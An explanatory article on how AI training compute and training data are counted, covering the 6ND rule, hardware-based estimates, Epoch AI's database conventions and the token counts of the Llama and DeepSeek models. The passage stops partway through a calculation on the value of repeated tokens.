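# Measuring training compute and data quantity comparably across AI model generations

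## How training compute and training data are counted

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training data is the text or other material the model learns from. For language models, it is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Forecasters of AI progress plot both quantities over time and extend the lines. Most points on those charts are estimates, because developers rarely report training compute, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Estimators work from partial information and follow counting conventions, which are rules for what to count and in what unit. The common conventions were developed when training consisted almost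 entirely of learning to predict scraped web text. They are less suited to newer models, which also learn from heavily filtered text, text written by other models and their own attempts at tasks.

### The stages of training

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3 405B, the largest model in the Llama 3 family that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Before training starts, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces called tokens. In Llama 3, a token of English text averages just under four characters.

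Training begins with pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge corpus and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Llama 3 405B processed 15.6 trillion tokens during pre-training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One full pass over a dataset is an epoch. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but does not yet follow instructions.

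All later training is called post-training. It usually includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and, increasingly, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the attempt (a rollout) receives a score called a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that since January 2025 improvements in capability had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

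Models can also supply training material for other models. Synthetic data is text that a model has written or rewritten. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", usually a larger model, from either the teacher's written answers or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Both methods rely on compute used by another model, and estimators have to decide whether to include that compute in the finished model's total.

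### Counting operations: the 6ND rule

The number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens the model processes, D, are enough to estimate pre-training compute well. Most parameters are in matrices, and the model multiplies the list of numbers representing each token by these matrices. Each parameter in them is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

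The backward pass, which works out how to improve the prediction, costs twice as much. For each matrix the computer has to find how the error would change with the matrix's parameters, since these are what training adjusts. It also has to find how the error would change with the matrix's inputs, since the calculation for the preceding layer depends on them. Each of these is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works through the algebra. Changing the parameters themselves adds little, because it happens only once per batch, and a batch for Llama 3 405B held 16 million tokens. The sum is 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token:

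C ≈ 6 × N × D

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated training compute in FLOP as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Llama 3 405B, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP; *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. Llama 3 405B thus took about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3, mostly because it trained on 52 times as many tokens; it had only 2.3 times as many parameters.

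D is the number of tokens processed during training, which may exceed the number in the dataset. For example, training for four epochs on 1 trillion tokens gives a D of 4 trillion.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage. Attention takes more arithmetic per token as the passage gets longer. The textbook chapter shows that, under typical proportions, it adds a fraction T/8D to the rest of the arithmetic, where T is the length of the passage in tokens and D, in this formula only, is the width of the model (the length of the list of numbers for each token). Llama 3 405B has a width of 16,384 and trained mainly on passages of 8,192 tokens, so the fraction is one sixteenth. About 5% of its training used passages of 131,000 tokens, for which attention would roughly double the arithmetic. Erben and colleagues calculated this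 model's training compute both ways and got 3.8 × 10^25 operations with the simple rule and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation, a gap of 6 to 7%.

The 6ND formula omits a larger share of the compute for small models. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still uses 6ND as its standard and lists 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 9.46 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a third more, for a Llama 3 model of the same size and token count. That model's width is only 4,096, so attention on passages of 8,192 tokens would add a quarter to the 6ND figure, which may well explain most of the difference.

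Even the definition of N, the parameter count, has varied. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, whereas the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The table holds about 2 billion parameters in Llama 3 405B, or half a percent of the total, and about half a billion in the 8-billion-parameter version, or more than 6%.

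A much bigger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models replaces a single block of parameters with many separate blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N must count only the active parameters, those the model uses for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion. Using the total in the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of 33. Training it takes about an eighth as much compute per token as training Llama 3 405B, although it has four times as many parameters.

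### Counting from the hardware

When the developer has not disclosed parameters and tokens, an estimator can start from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or the network, and because some calculations cannot start until others finish. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3 405B, on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60% for language models.

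Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for a database of AI models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, works through the case of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI built in 2020. OpenAI had disclosed that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip, or one day by 2,500 of them. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. With 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is

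2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Two of those inputs, the number format and the utilisation rate, are guesses. OpenAI had not stated the number format, and the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 at 50% utilisation, the top of the range Epoch AI considers typical. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations from the model when it has the details.

Chip-days are of little use for comparisons across years unless they are converted to FLOP, because chips get faster. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an older guide, has a table of hardware speeds in which the average 16-bit peak speed of the chips in published papers rises about twentyfold between 2017 and 2021. When counting FLOP, some authors treat a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two, which can double or halve a figure. Halving the number of bits in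 the number format typically doubles a chip's speed, so the estimator has to use the peak speed for the format used in the run. The usual convention counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* equates the two methods, with speed multiplied by time on one side and 6ND on the other. In the main stage of Llama 3 405B's pre-training, each chip achieved 400 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 16,384 chips would need about 67 days of uninterrupted work to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is a plausible length for such a run. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the speed at which the chips process tokens and the number of operations the model requires per token. A published utilisation figure therefore already contains something close to the 6ND estimate.

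The JRC study compares the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to apply both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so agreement varies considerably from model to model. An earlier comparison cited in the study found a gap of at most a factor of two, even when estimators had to guess some of the inputs. These gaps are small compared with the differences between model generations, which can be factors of ten or a hundred. However, they come from a favourable case, in which both methods measure the same training run and there is no dispute about where it begins and ends.

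### Why forecasters want comparable series

Compute is useful for forecasting because model performance varies with it fairly regularly. Meta's researchers trained a set of small models on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, fitted curves to the results, and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The extrapolation gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, close to the size of the model they built. A related forecast of that model's score on a set of science questions was only slightly too low.

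Forecasts for the whole industry apply similar reasoning to a series of models from different developers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows five times per year, or doubles every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is four to six times per year, and over five years those two rates compound to about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold. Bengio and colleagues report that datasets grow by an average of 2.5 times per year, and cite forecasts that the compute of the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 before energy, chips or data impose a hard limit. At five times per year, compute would grow 125-fold in three years.

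When training compute grows fivefold a year, the factor of 1.4 between the two counting methods equals about two and a half months of growth. An error of the same proportion in every model shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its growth rate, but an error that changes over time distorts the rate. Suppose a counting convention omits one kind of training, which grows from nothing to half of all training compute over two years. If recorded compute grows fivefold a year over that period, actual compute grows about sevenfold a year.

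### Three recurring problems

Errors that drift in this way have three main sources: which operations the total includes, what a unit of data is worth, and whether data and experience can be added together.

Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B covers only pre-training. The omission hardly matters here, because Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers added only about 1%. But they put the post-training share at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. Distillation can change the total much more. *Scaling with Collapse* reports that training Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, took 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP. Including the forward passes in which a teacher model processed the same text raises the total to 2.46 × 10^24, and including the teacher's own training raises it to 5.80 × 10^24. (The last addition matches, within rounding,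 the compute the paper lists for the larger Gemma 3 27B.) The widest count is 4.3 times the narrowest, a difference equal to nearly eleven months of growth on the industry trend, even though the model and its benchmark scores are the same. All three counts are valid, but the narrowest measures the compute used in this one run, while the widest measures what it would take to produce such a model from nothing. Counters must also decide whether to include experiments and failed runs, and Epoch AI's database and EU law each have their own rules for what to count.

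Token counts don't measure data quality. The 6ND rule counts a trillion tokens of raw web pages the same as a trillion tokens of carefully selected textbooks, although a model may learn far more from one than from the other. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that activates at most 16 billion parameters per token, against 49 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and performs on par with it in DeepSeek's own tests. The paper credits the results partly to substantial improvements in how pre-training data is selected and prepared, but the size of that contribution is unclear because the architecture also changed. Token and compute counts don't capture this kind of improvement, so a forecaster who looked only at those inputs could mistake better data for slower growth.

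Reinforcement learning makes it unclear what to count as data. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 mathematics problems 1,000 times each and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. The dataset size could be recorded as 1,000 problems, a million attempts or 10 billion tokens. Researchers often call this material experience, because the model produces it by acting. Each token of web text comes with a correct answer, the token that follows, whereas an attempt of thousands of tokens may earn only a single score. The tokens also depend on how capable the model already was when it wrote them. Compute from pre-training and reinforcement learning can be added together because both are measured in FLOP, even if an operation in one stage improves the model more than an operation in the other. There is no agreed way to convert between tokens of text and tokens of experience.

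## Epoch AI's model database: the rules behind widely used trend lines

Many published charts of AI training compute come from a database that Epoch AI started for a 2022 paper with compute estimates for 98 notable models. It now tracks more than 3,700 models, the oldest from the 1950s, according to *Notable AI models* by Our World in Data, a website on long-run global trends. Our World in Data draws its AI charts from the database, and *The Economist* has also used it. Epoch AI says the UK government and the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report, are among those who cite its research.

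Many of the database's entries are incomplete. Epoch AI's *Records*, the page that defines the database's fields, lists 3,731 models, of which 1,429 (38%) have a training compute figure and 2,377 (64%) have a parameter count. Only 63 have a utilisation figure, so estimates based on hardware usually use an assumed value.

### Which operations count

Epoch AI counts a fused multiply-add, the chip instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step, as two operations, because chip makers usually quote speeds that way. For some older systems that calculated with whole numbers, it records integer operations instead of floating-point ones. It follows the usual convention of not adjusting for precision.

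Ignoring precision adds some growth to the series. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so a developer that moved from 32-bit to 8-bit training over eight years could record four times as many operations from the same number of similar chips, an increase of 19% a year from precision alone. Whether this growth is real depends on how much a model learns from a less precise operation. If it learns about as much as from a more precise one, ignoring precision is sensible.

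Developers often don't disclose the number format used in training. When they don't, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic if the chip has circuits built to speed it up. If the run actually used 8-bit arithmetic, this assumption would halve the compute estimate, provided the run achieved the utilisation Epoch AI assumed.

Epoch AI has described its treatment of fine-tuning in three different ways. Its *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning. The current *Estimation* page counts pre-training, including that of any base model the developer built on, but puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind policy staff, Epoch AI described its method as an unweighted sum of pre-training and post-training compute. That sum excludes ancillary uses such as generating synthetic data, which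 amounted to about a quarter of the pre-training budget in the extreme case of Microsoft's Phi-4. The current *Records* page still uses the older guide's wording.

These descriptions conflict because "fine-tuning" on the *Estimation* page can include "post-training", the later stages of a developer's own training, as well as someone else's adaptation of an existing model. The page classes training as fine-tuning if the authors call it that or if a pre-trained model clearly enters a distinct phase of training. DeepSeek-R1 seems to meet that test, since DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to its finished DeepSeek-V3 base model. The compute for that reinforcement learning would then go into the separate column under the *Estimation* rule and into the total under the 2025 description. Users can't easily convert between the two conventions because only 260 models have a figure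 for fine-tuning compute.

For older models the discrepancy is trivial. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act, and an error of a few percent is small compared with the other uncertainties. The discrepancy matters more now, because Epoch AI expected in 2025 that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. Suppose that true compute rises fivefold a year for six years and that post-training makes up half of the last model's compute. If the last entry omits post-training and the earlier entries include it, growth appears to be 4.5-fold a year over the whole period but only 3.5-fold a year over the final two years. A series that mixes the conventions is still usable for estimating long-run growth, but it is unreliable for judging whether growth has recently slowed.

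Because a fine-tuned model's compute figure includes its base model's pre-training, one large training run can appear in the database several times. Analysts have to remove these duplicates. Epoch AI drops fine-tuned models when it studies what drives compute growth, and it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model when it projects how many models will pass a given threshold. The training time field, however, excludes time spent on a previously published base model, so dividing a fine-tuned model's compute by its training time gives an impossibly high speed.

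### Why "datapoints" is not one unit

For training data, Epoch AI counts distinct datapoints, so a dataset repeated four times during training counts once. In the older guide, the unit depends on the task: words for language models and speech recognition, images for image classification, captions for image captioning, and timesteps for reinforcement learning. A timestep is one step of a game or simulation, in which the learner typically acts once.

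Counting each datapoint once shows how much material a developer had, but the 6ND rule needs a count that includes repeated passes. Converting between the two counts requires the number of epochs, which the database has for 809 models, or 22%.

The unit for text has also changed. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, a chart built from the database, gives the unit for language as words in one place and tokens in another. By the usual rule of thumb, four tokens of English make about three words, so the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3 405B could also appear as roughly 12 trillion words. That error is small on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude, but if the unit changed from words to tokens between two generations of a model, the same amount of data could appear to have grown by a third.

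Our World in Data explains that Epoch AI typically counts datapoints in the smallest unit that triggers an update of the model. This can't be literally true for tokens, since a language model's parameters change once per batch of millions of tokens. The intended meaning is presumably the smallest unit for which the model makes a prediction. Even then, the rule can conflict with the guide's list of units. For example, a model might learn from a million 32-by-32-pixel images by predicting each one pixel by pixel, roughly as ImageGPT did. The dataset then has a million datapoints if the unit is the image, but about a billion if it is the pixel, the smallest unit predicted.

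The chart puts language, vision and game-playing systems on one vertical axis, with a warning that readers can compare systems directly only within a domain. A trend across domains can show growth that comes only from a change in the mix of models. For example, every image model might learn from 10 million images and every language model from 1 trillion words, year after year. If the mix shifted over some years from nine in ten being image models to nine in ten being language models, the average dataset would grow 10,000-fold on the logarithmic scale that such charts use.

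Separating the domains worked well when each model belonged to only one. Current language models often learn from both text and images, and they also go through reinforcement learning, so several of the guide's units apply to them at once. For a model that writes out an answer, a timestep might be a token, a tool command or a whole attempt, and the guide doesn't specify which.

### Confidence bands and compute inferred from test scores

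Each record has one confidence label, which covers compute, parameters and dataset size and reflects whichever is least certain. The true value has a 90% probability of being within a factor of 3 of the recorded one if the label is "Confident", a factor of 10 if it is "Likely" and a factor of 31 if it is "Speculative". Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates these numerical definitions to June 2024. Before then, the labels only described how many assumptions an estimate needed.

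Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, is a typical "Confident" record. Its notes contain two estimates of training compute, 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from chip-hours and 8.4 × 10^23 from the 6ND rule, which differ by 9%. Records that rely on a guessed utilisation are usually "Confident" too, because the plausible range is narrow. MedBERT, a medical language model, is rated "Likely" because its developers trained it for a week on one V100 chip but didn't report the arithmetic precision, which could change the estimate fourfold. The estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is "Speculative" because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of training.

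The bands are wide compared with the trend. At fivefold growth per year, a factor of 3 equals about 8 months of growth, a factor of 10 about 17 months and a factor of 31 about 26 months. A single speculative record therefore can't show whether a developer is ahead of the trend or behind it. A line fitted through dozens of models is much more reliable if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel out. Errors for secretive developers may not be independent, because Epoch AI fills gaps by comparison with similar models of the same period, so one wrong assumption can affect several entries.

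When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate the model's training compute from its scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models for which both are known. It then finds the compute at which the curve matches the undisclosed model's score. To check the method, Epoch AI holds back some benchmark results and sees whether the fitted values stay reasonable. It also combines the estimate with whatever is known about the developer's hardware.

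Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores can't serve as evidence about how performance depends on compute. Suppose the curve of scores against compute passes through 60% at 10^25 FLOP, and a model with unknown compute scores 60%. The method assigns it 10^25 FLOP, which puts it exactly on the curve whatever its true compute was. Each such point makes the relationship look tighter without adding information. Epoch AI therefore advises analysts to exclude these estimates from studies of benchmarks and compute, and the database has an estimation method field they can use to filter them out.

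The method can also distort the growth trend. If better data let the model reach 60% with a third of the usual compute, the method would still assign it 10^25 FLOP, three times the true figure, and the database would record the improvement in data as extra compute. Reinforcement learning can cause the same error, since it can raise scores sharply with little extra compute. Epoch AI limits the problem by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This works if the undisclosed model is no more efficient than the reference group, which is difficult to check when the developer has disclosed nothing.

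### The growth rates and the choice of models

The often-quoted estimate that training compute grows 4 to 5 times per year comes from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covers models released up to May 2024. That range summarises several trends, and the faster ones lead to very different forecasts. The last column of the table shows what each rate would produce over five years.

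| Models included | Period | Growth per year (confidence interval) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) | 1,200× |
| Frontier models (top 10 by compute at release) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) | 4,200× |
| Frontier models, earlier definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7× (3.4 to 4.0) | 690× |
| Frontier models (top 10) | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) | 1,300× |
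| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4 to 12.2) | 77,000× |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1 to 7.3) | 3,100× |

The figure for notable language models is the most misleading to extrapolate, because much of the 9.5-fold growth was a one-time catch-up. Language models started far below the largest AI systems of 2017 and caught up with them around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. After mid-2020, the largest language models grew about fivefold a year, in line with the frontier as a whole.

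Redefining "frontier" changed the growth rate almost as much as switching to a different set of models would. Epoch AI's earlier definition counted any model whose training compute was well above the average for its two-year window (0.76 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale), so the threshold depended partly on how many small models the database contained. With the same data, compute grows 3.7-fold a year under the earlier definition and 5.3-fold under the top-10 definition, a sixfold difference after five years. The length of the list matters much less, since Epoch AI tried every length from 5 to 20 and found rates between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold. That is reassuring because its documentation is also inconsistent on this point. *Records* defines frontier models as the top 5, while *AI Models*, the front page of the database, defines them as the top 10.

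The start date and the treatment of outliers also change the result. Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, possibly because developers had by then used up the spare capacity on small clusters, though Epoch AI isn't confident in that explanation. The rate of 4.2 since 2018 excludes two versions of the Go-playing system AlphaGo, which used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3.

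The November 2026 estimate for frontier language models matches the 2024 analysis, and Epoch AI puts the total rise along the top-5 trend since 2020 at roughly 10,000-fold. Growth is slower when only the single largest model is counted. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025 and the largest run in a 2026 summary by Epoch AI, took about 5 × 10^26. That is an increase of roughly 4.2-fold a year, near the bottom of the trend's confidence interval. Two points are a weak basis for any rate. Even with five of OpenAI's main GPT models, Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 10.9-fold growth a year had an interval from 4 to 63.

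Epoch AI tested the 4-to-5 range by extrapolating from GPT-3. Fourfold growth predicts that the largest model would use 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 in December 2023. Fivefold growth predicts 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimates for the models that appeared in those months, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, were 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. These estimates match the predictions well, but the GPT-4 figure is speculative, with a range from under 10^24 to over 6 × 10^26.

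Selecting models by compute can also hide declines in compute at the frontier. To enter the top 10, a model has to exceed the tenth-largest training compute so far, and that threshold never falls. If a leading developer released a flagship model trained with much less compute than its predecessor, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5, the model might not appear in the series. If most developers did the same, the chart would mainly show a lack of new points.

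The "notable" group doesn't have this problem to the same degree, but its membership depends partly on cost. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists several ways to qualify, one of which is a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, whichever is higher. This threshold rises once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million. Cheaper models have to qualify in other ways, such as by citations, for which *Inclusion* sets a threshold of 5,000, though the front page still gives 1,000. Because citations take years to accumulate and a very large model qualifies on release, the latest part of the series contains too many large models. This raises the measured growth rate until the smaller models are added.

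### What undisclosed compute does to the trend

Even notable models often lack a compute estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models for 2023, of which 44 had an estimate. Of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, only 84 were notable and had an estimate. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes this mostly to gaps in coverage, including leading developers' tendency to publish fewer details.

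The gaps are now widest for the most resource-intensive systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of theirs, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, lists training data and training compute among the topics on which companies are most secretive.

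Epoch AI's study of what drives compute growth illustrates how much missing data can distort a growth rate. For frontier models since 2018, chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. The product is 3.6-fold growth a year, but recorded compute grew 4.2-fold. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since each trend comes from a different subset of models. When it used only models for which it had all three inputs, the product rose to 4.3. Over five years, annual growth rates of 3.6-fold and 4.2-fold lead to totals that differ by a factor of about two.

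If the largest models have no compute estimate, smaller ones take their places in the top 10 and recent growth looks too slow. For example, if the latest leading model is three times as large as the largest one with a figure, true growth of 5-fold a year over six years would appear as 4.2-fold. When Epoch AI does estimate a secretive developer's training run, it may assume that the run resembled typical ones of the time, which pulls the estimate towards the existing trend. A forecaster who wants to know whether growth has changed should therefore give most weight to compute that developers reported themselves, which Our World in Data now marks in a separate colour.

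## The Llama models: what a count of training tokens measures

Token totals are not directly comparable across model generations, though they look more reliable than compute estimates because developers publish them directly. Meta has given a total for every generation of its Llama language models, rising from 1.4 trillion tokens in February 2023 to about 40 trillion in April 2025. DeepSeek's V3 and V4 models extend the series to 2026. Over those years, the developers also changed how much text fits in a token, how often they repeated text, how strictly they filtered it and whether they counted images.

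| Model | Release | Tokens processed | Active parameters | 6ND compute (FLOP) | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | February 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | Text |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 2.0 trillion | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Text |
| Llama 3 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Text |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Text |
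| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | about 40 trillion | 17 billion | 4.1 × 10^24 | Text, images, video |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | about 22 trillion | 17 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | Text, images, video |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Text |

Training on more tokens does not always take more compute. Llama 4 Scout processed 2.6 times as many tokens as Llama 3 405B with about a ninth of the compute, because Scout uses only 17 billion parameters for each token.

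Some Llama generations have more than one reported token total because the figure varies by model or source. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports 1.4 trillion tokens for the two larger Llama 1 models and 1.0 trillion for the two smaller ones. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 2.0 trillion for every size of Llama 2, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 1.8 trillion. For Llama 4, Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, while Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a training mixture of more than 30 trillion.

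The trend line depends on which Llama 4 model we use. Llama 4 came out about eight and a half months after Llama 3 405B. Over that interval, the token count grew 1.6-fold a year if we use Maverick's total and 3.8-fold a year if we use Scout's.

### Tokenisers and bytes

Byte-pair encoding, the method behind the Llama tokenisers, builds a fixed vocabulary of text pieces. It starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a longer piece until the vocabulary is full. A larger vocabulary has room for more long pieces, so the same text needs fewer tokens.

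Llama 1 and Llama 2 share a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Meta expanded it to 128,000 for Llama 3, and the average token in a sample of English text grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. A million characters of that text therefore take about 315,000 tokens with the older tokeniser and 254,000 with the newer one, or 20% fewer. By the 6ND rule, the compute needed to train a model of a given size on the same text also falls by 20%.

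Because the tokeniser changed, the token count understates the growth in data. If all the text were like Meta's English sample, the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3 405B would be 19.4 trillion in Llama 2's tokeniser. The amount of text would then have grown 9.7-fold between the two generations, while the token count grew 7.8-fold.

The size of the correction depends on the language. *Megrez-Omni Technical Report* (2025) compares Llama 2's tokeniser with one that has 120,000 pieces chosen for Chinese and English. On English, the two average 3.78 and 4.28 bytes per token, a difference of 13%. On Chinese, they average 1.87 and 5.02, so Llama 2's tokeniser produces 2.7 times as many tokens for the same text. The first Llama vocabulary contained fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and the tokeniser encoded the others byte by byte. In *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA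 and Alpaca* (2023), adding about 18,000 Chinese pieces to that vocabulary roughly halved the number of tokens.

This matters for Llama 4, which Meta says was trained on ten times as many multilingual tokens as Llama 3. Multilingual tokens made up 8% of Llama 3's data, or about 1.2 trillion, which implies about 12 trillion for Llama 4. That would be roughly a third of Llama 4's total, so a correction based on English could be far off.

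The amount of text per token also depends on the kind of text. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) finds that, for most models, it varies nearly tenfold between emojis and essays or code. Essays have about 25% more text per token than technical prose. Llama 1's training data shows a similar spread. Dividing the disk size of each source by its number of tokens gives about 3.9 bytes per token for web pages but only 2.8 for scientific papers. Llama 3's data was much more technical than Llama 1's, with 25% mathematics and reasoning and 17% code, and this probably offset part of the gain in text per token from the larger vocabulary.

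Counting bytes avoids the dependence on a tokeniser. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of 3.7 bytes per token for Llama 2 and 4.4 for Llama 3. At those rates, Llama 1 processed about 5.2 terabytes of text, Llama 2 about 7.4 and Llama 3 405B about 69. The published disk sizes of Llama 1's sources also add up to 5.2 terabytes when each is multiplied by the number of passes over it.

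Researchers already use bytes to compare how well models predict text. Error per token is misleading when tokenisers differ, because a longer token contains more text to predict. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) therefore uses bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions. A lower score is better. On one standard test set, DeepSeek-V3 scores 0.548 and Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.542.

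Bytes have drawbacks as a unit of training data. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so a byte of Chinese and a byte of English don't hold the same amount of language. A byte count is also ambiguous unless we know whether the files are compressed. Nor is it enough to estimate compute with the 6ND rule, which uses the number of steps a model runs. The model built by Pagnoni and colleagues reads raw bytes but groups them into "patches", and its largest component runs once per patch. With patches of 8 bytes, that component runs 500 billion steps to process 4 trillion bytes, whereas Llama 3's tokeniser would turn the same bytes into about 900 billion tokens.

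The DeepSeek models are easier to compare. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the V4 models reuse V3's tokeniser with a few special tokens added, and DeepSeek (2026) lists text as their only modality in its technical documentation. The total number of training tokens rose 2.2-fold in sixteen months, or about 1.8-fold a year. That is slower than the 2.5-fold average growth in datasets cited earlier, though two models from one developer can't show that the industry has slowed.

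### Unique tokens and tokens seen

The number of tokens processed counts a passage every time the model sees it. Llama 1's documentation, unusually, reports how often the model saw each source. During training on 1.4 trillion tokens, the model saw Wikipedia 2.45 times, books 2.23 times and most web text about 1.1 times, but only 64% of the available computer code. Dividing each source's tokens by its number of passes gives about 1.26 trillion distinct tokens in the dataset. This figure is probably still too high, because two of the sources are differently processed versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and are likely to overlap.

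Repetition may also explain some of the conflicting totals. Meta oversampled the most factual sources for Llama 2, so 1.8 trillion could be the size of the corpus and 2.0 trillion the number of tokens processed. If Llama 4's mixture contained 30 trillion tokens, Scout's training covered it about 1.3 times and Maverick's covered about three quarters of it.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, proposed an exchange rate between repeated and fresh tokens. They assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction of its value with each repetition, so the value of successive passes shrinks geometrically. Adding up the passes gives approximately

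D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one) and D' is the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much. R* sets how quickly repeated tokens lose value. The researchers estimated it at about 15 from their experiments, so by the fifteenth repeat a token is worth 1/e, or 37%, of a fresh one.

For 1 trillion unique tokens, four epochs means three repeats, and the result in trillions is

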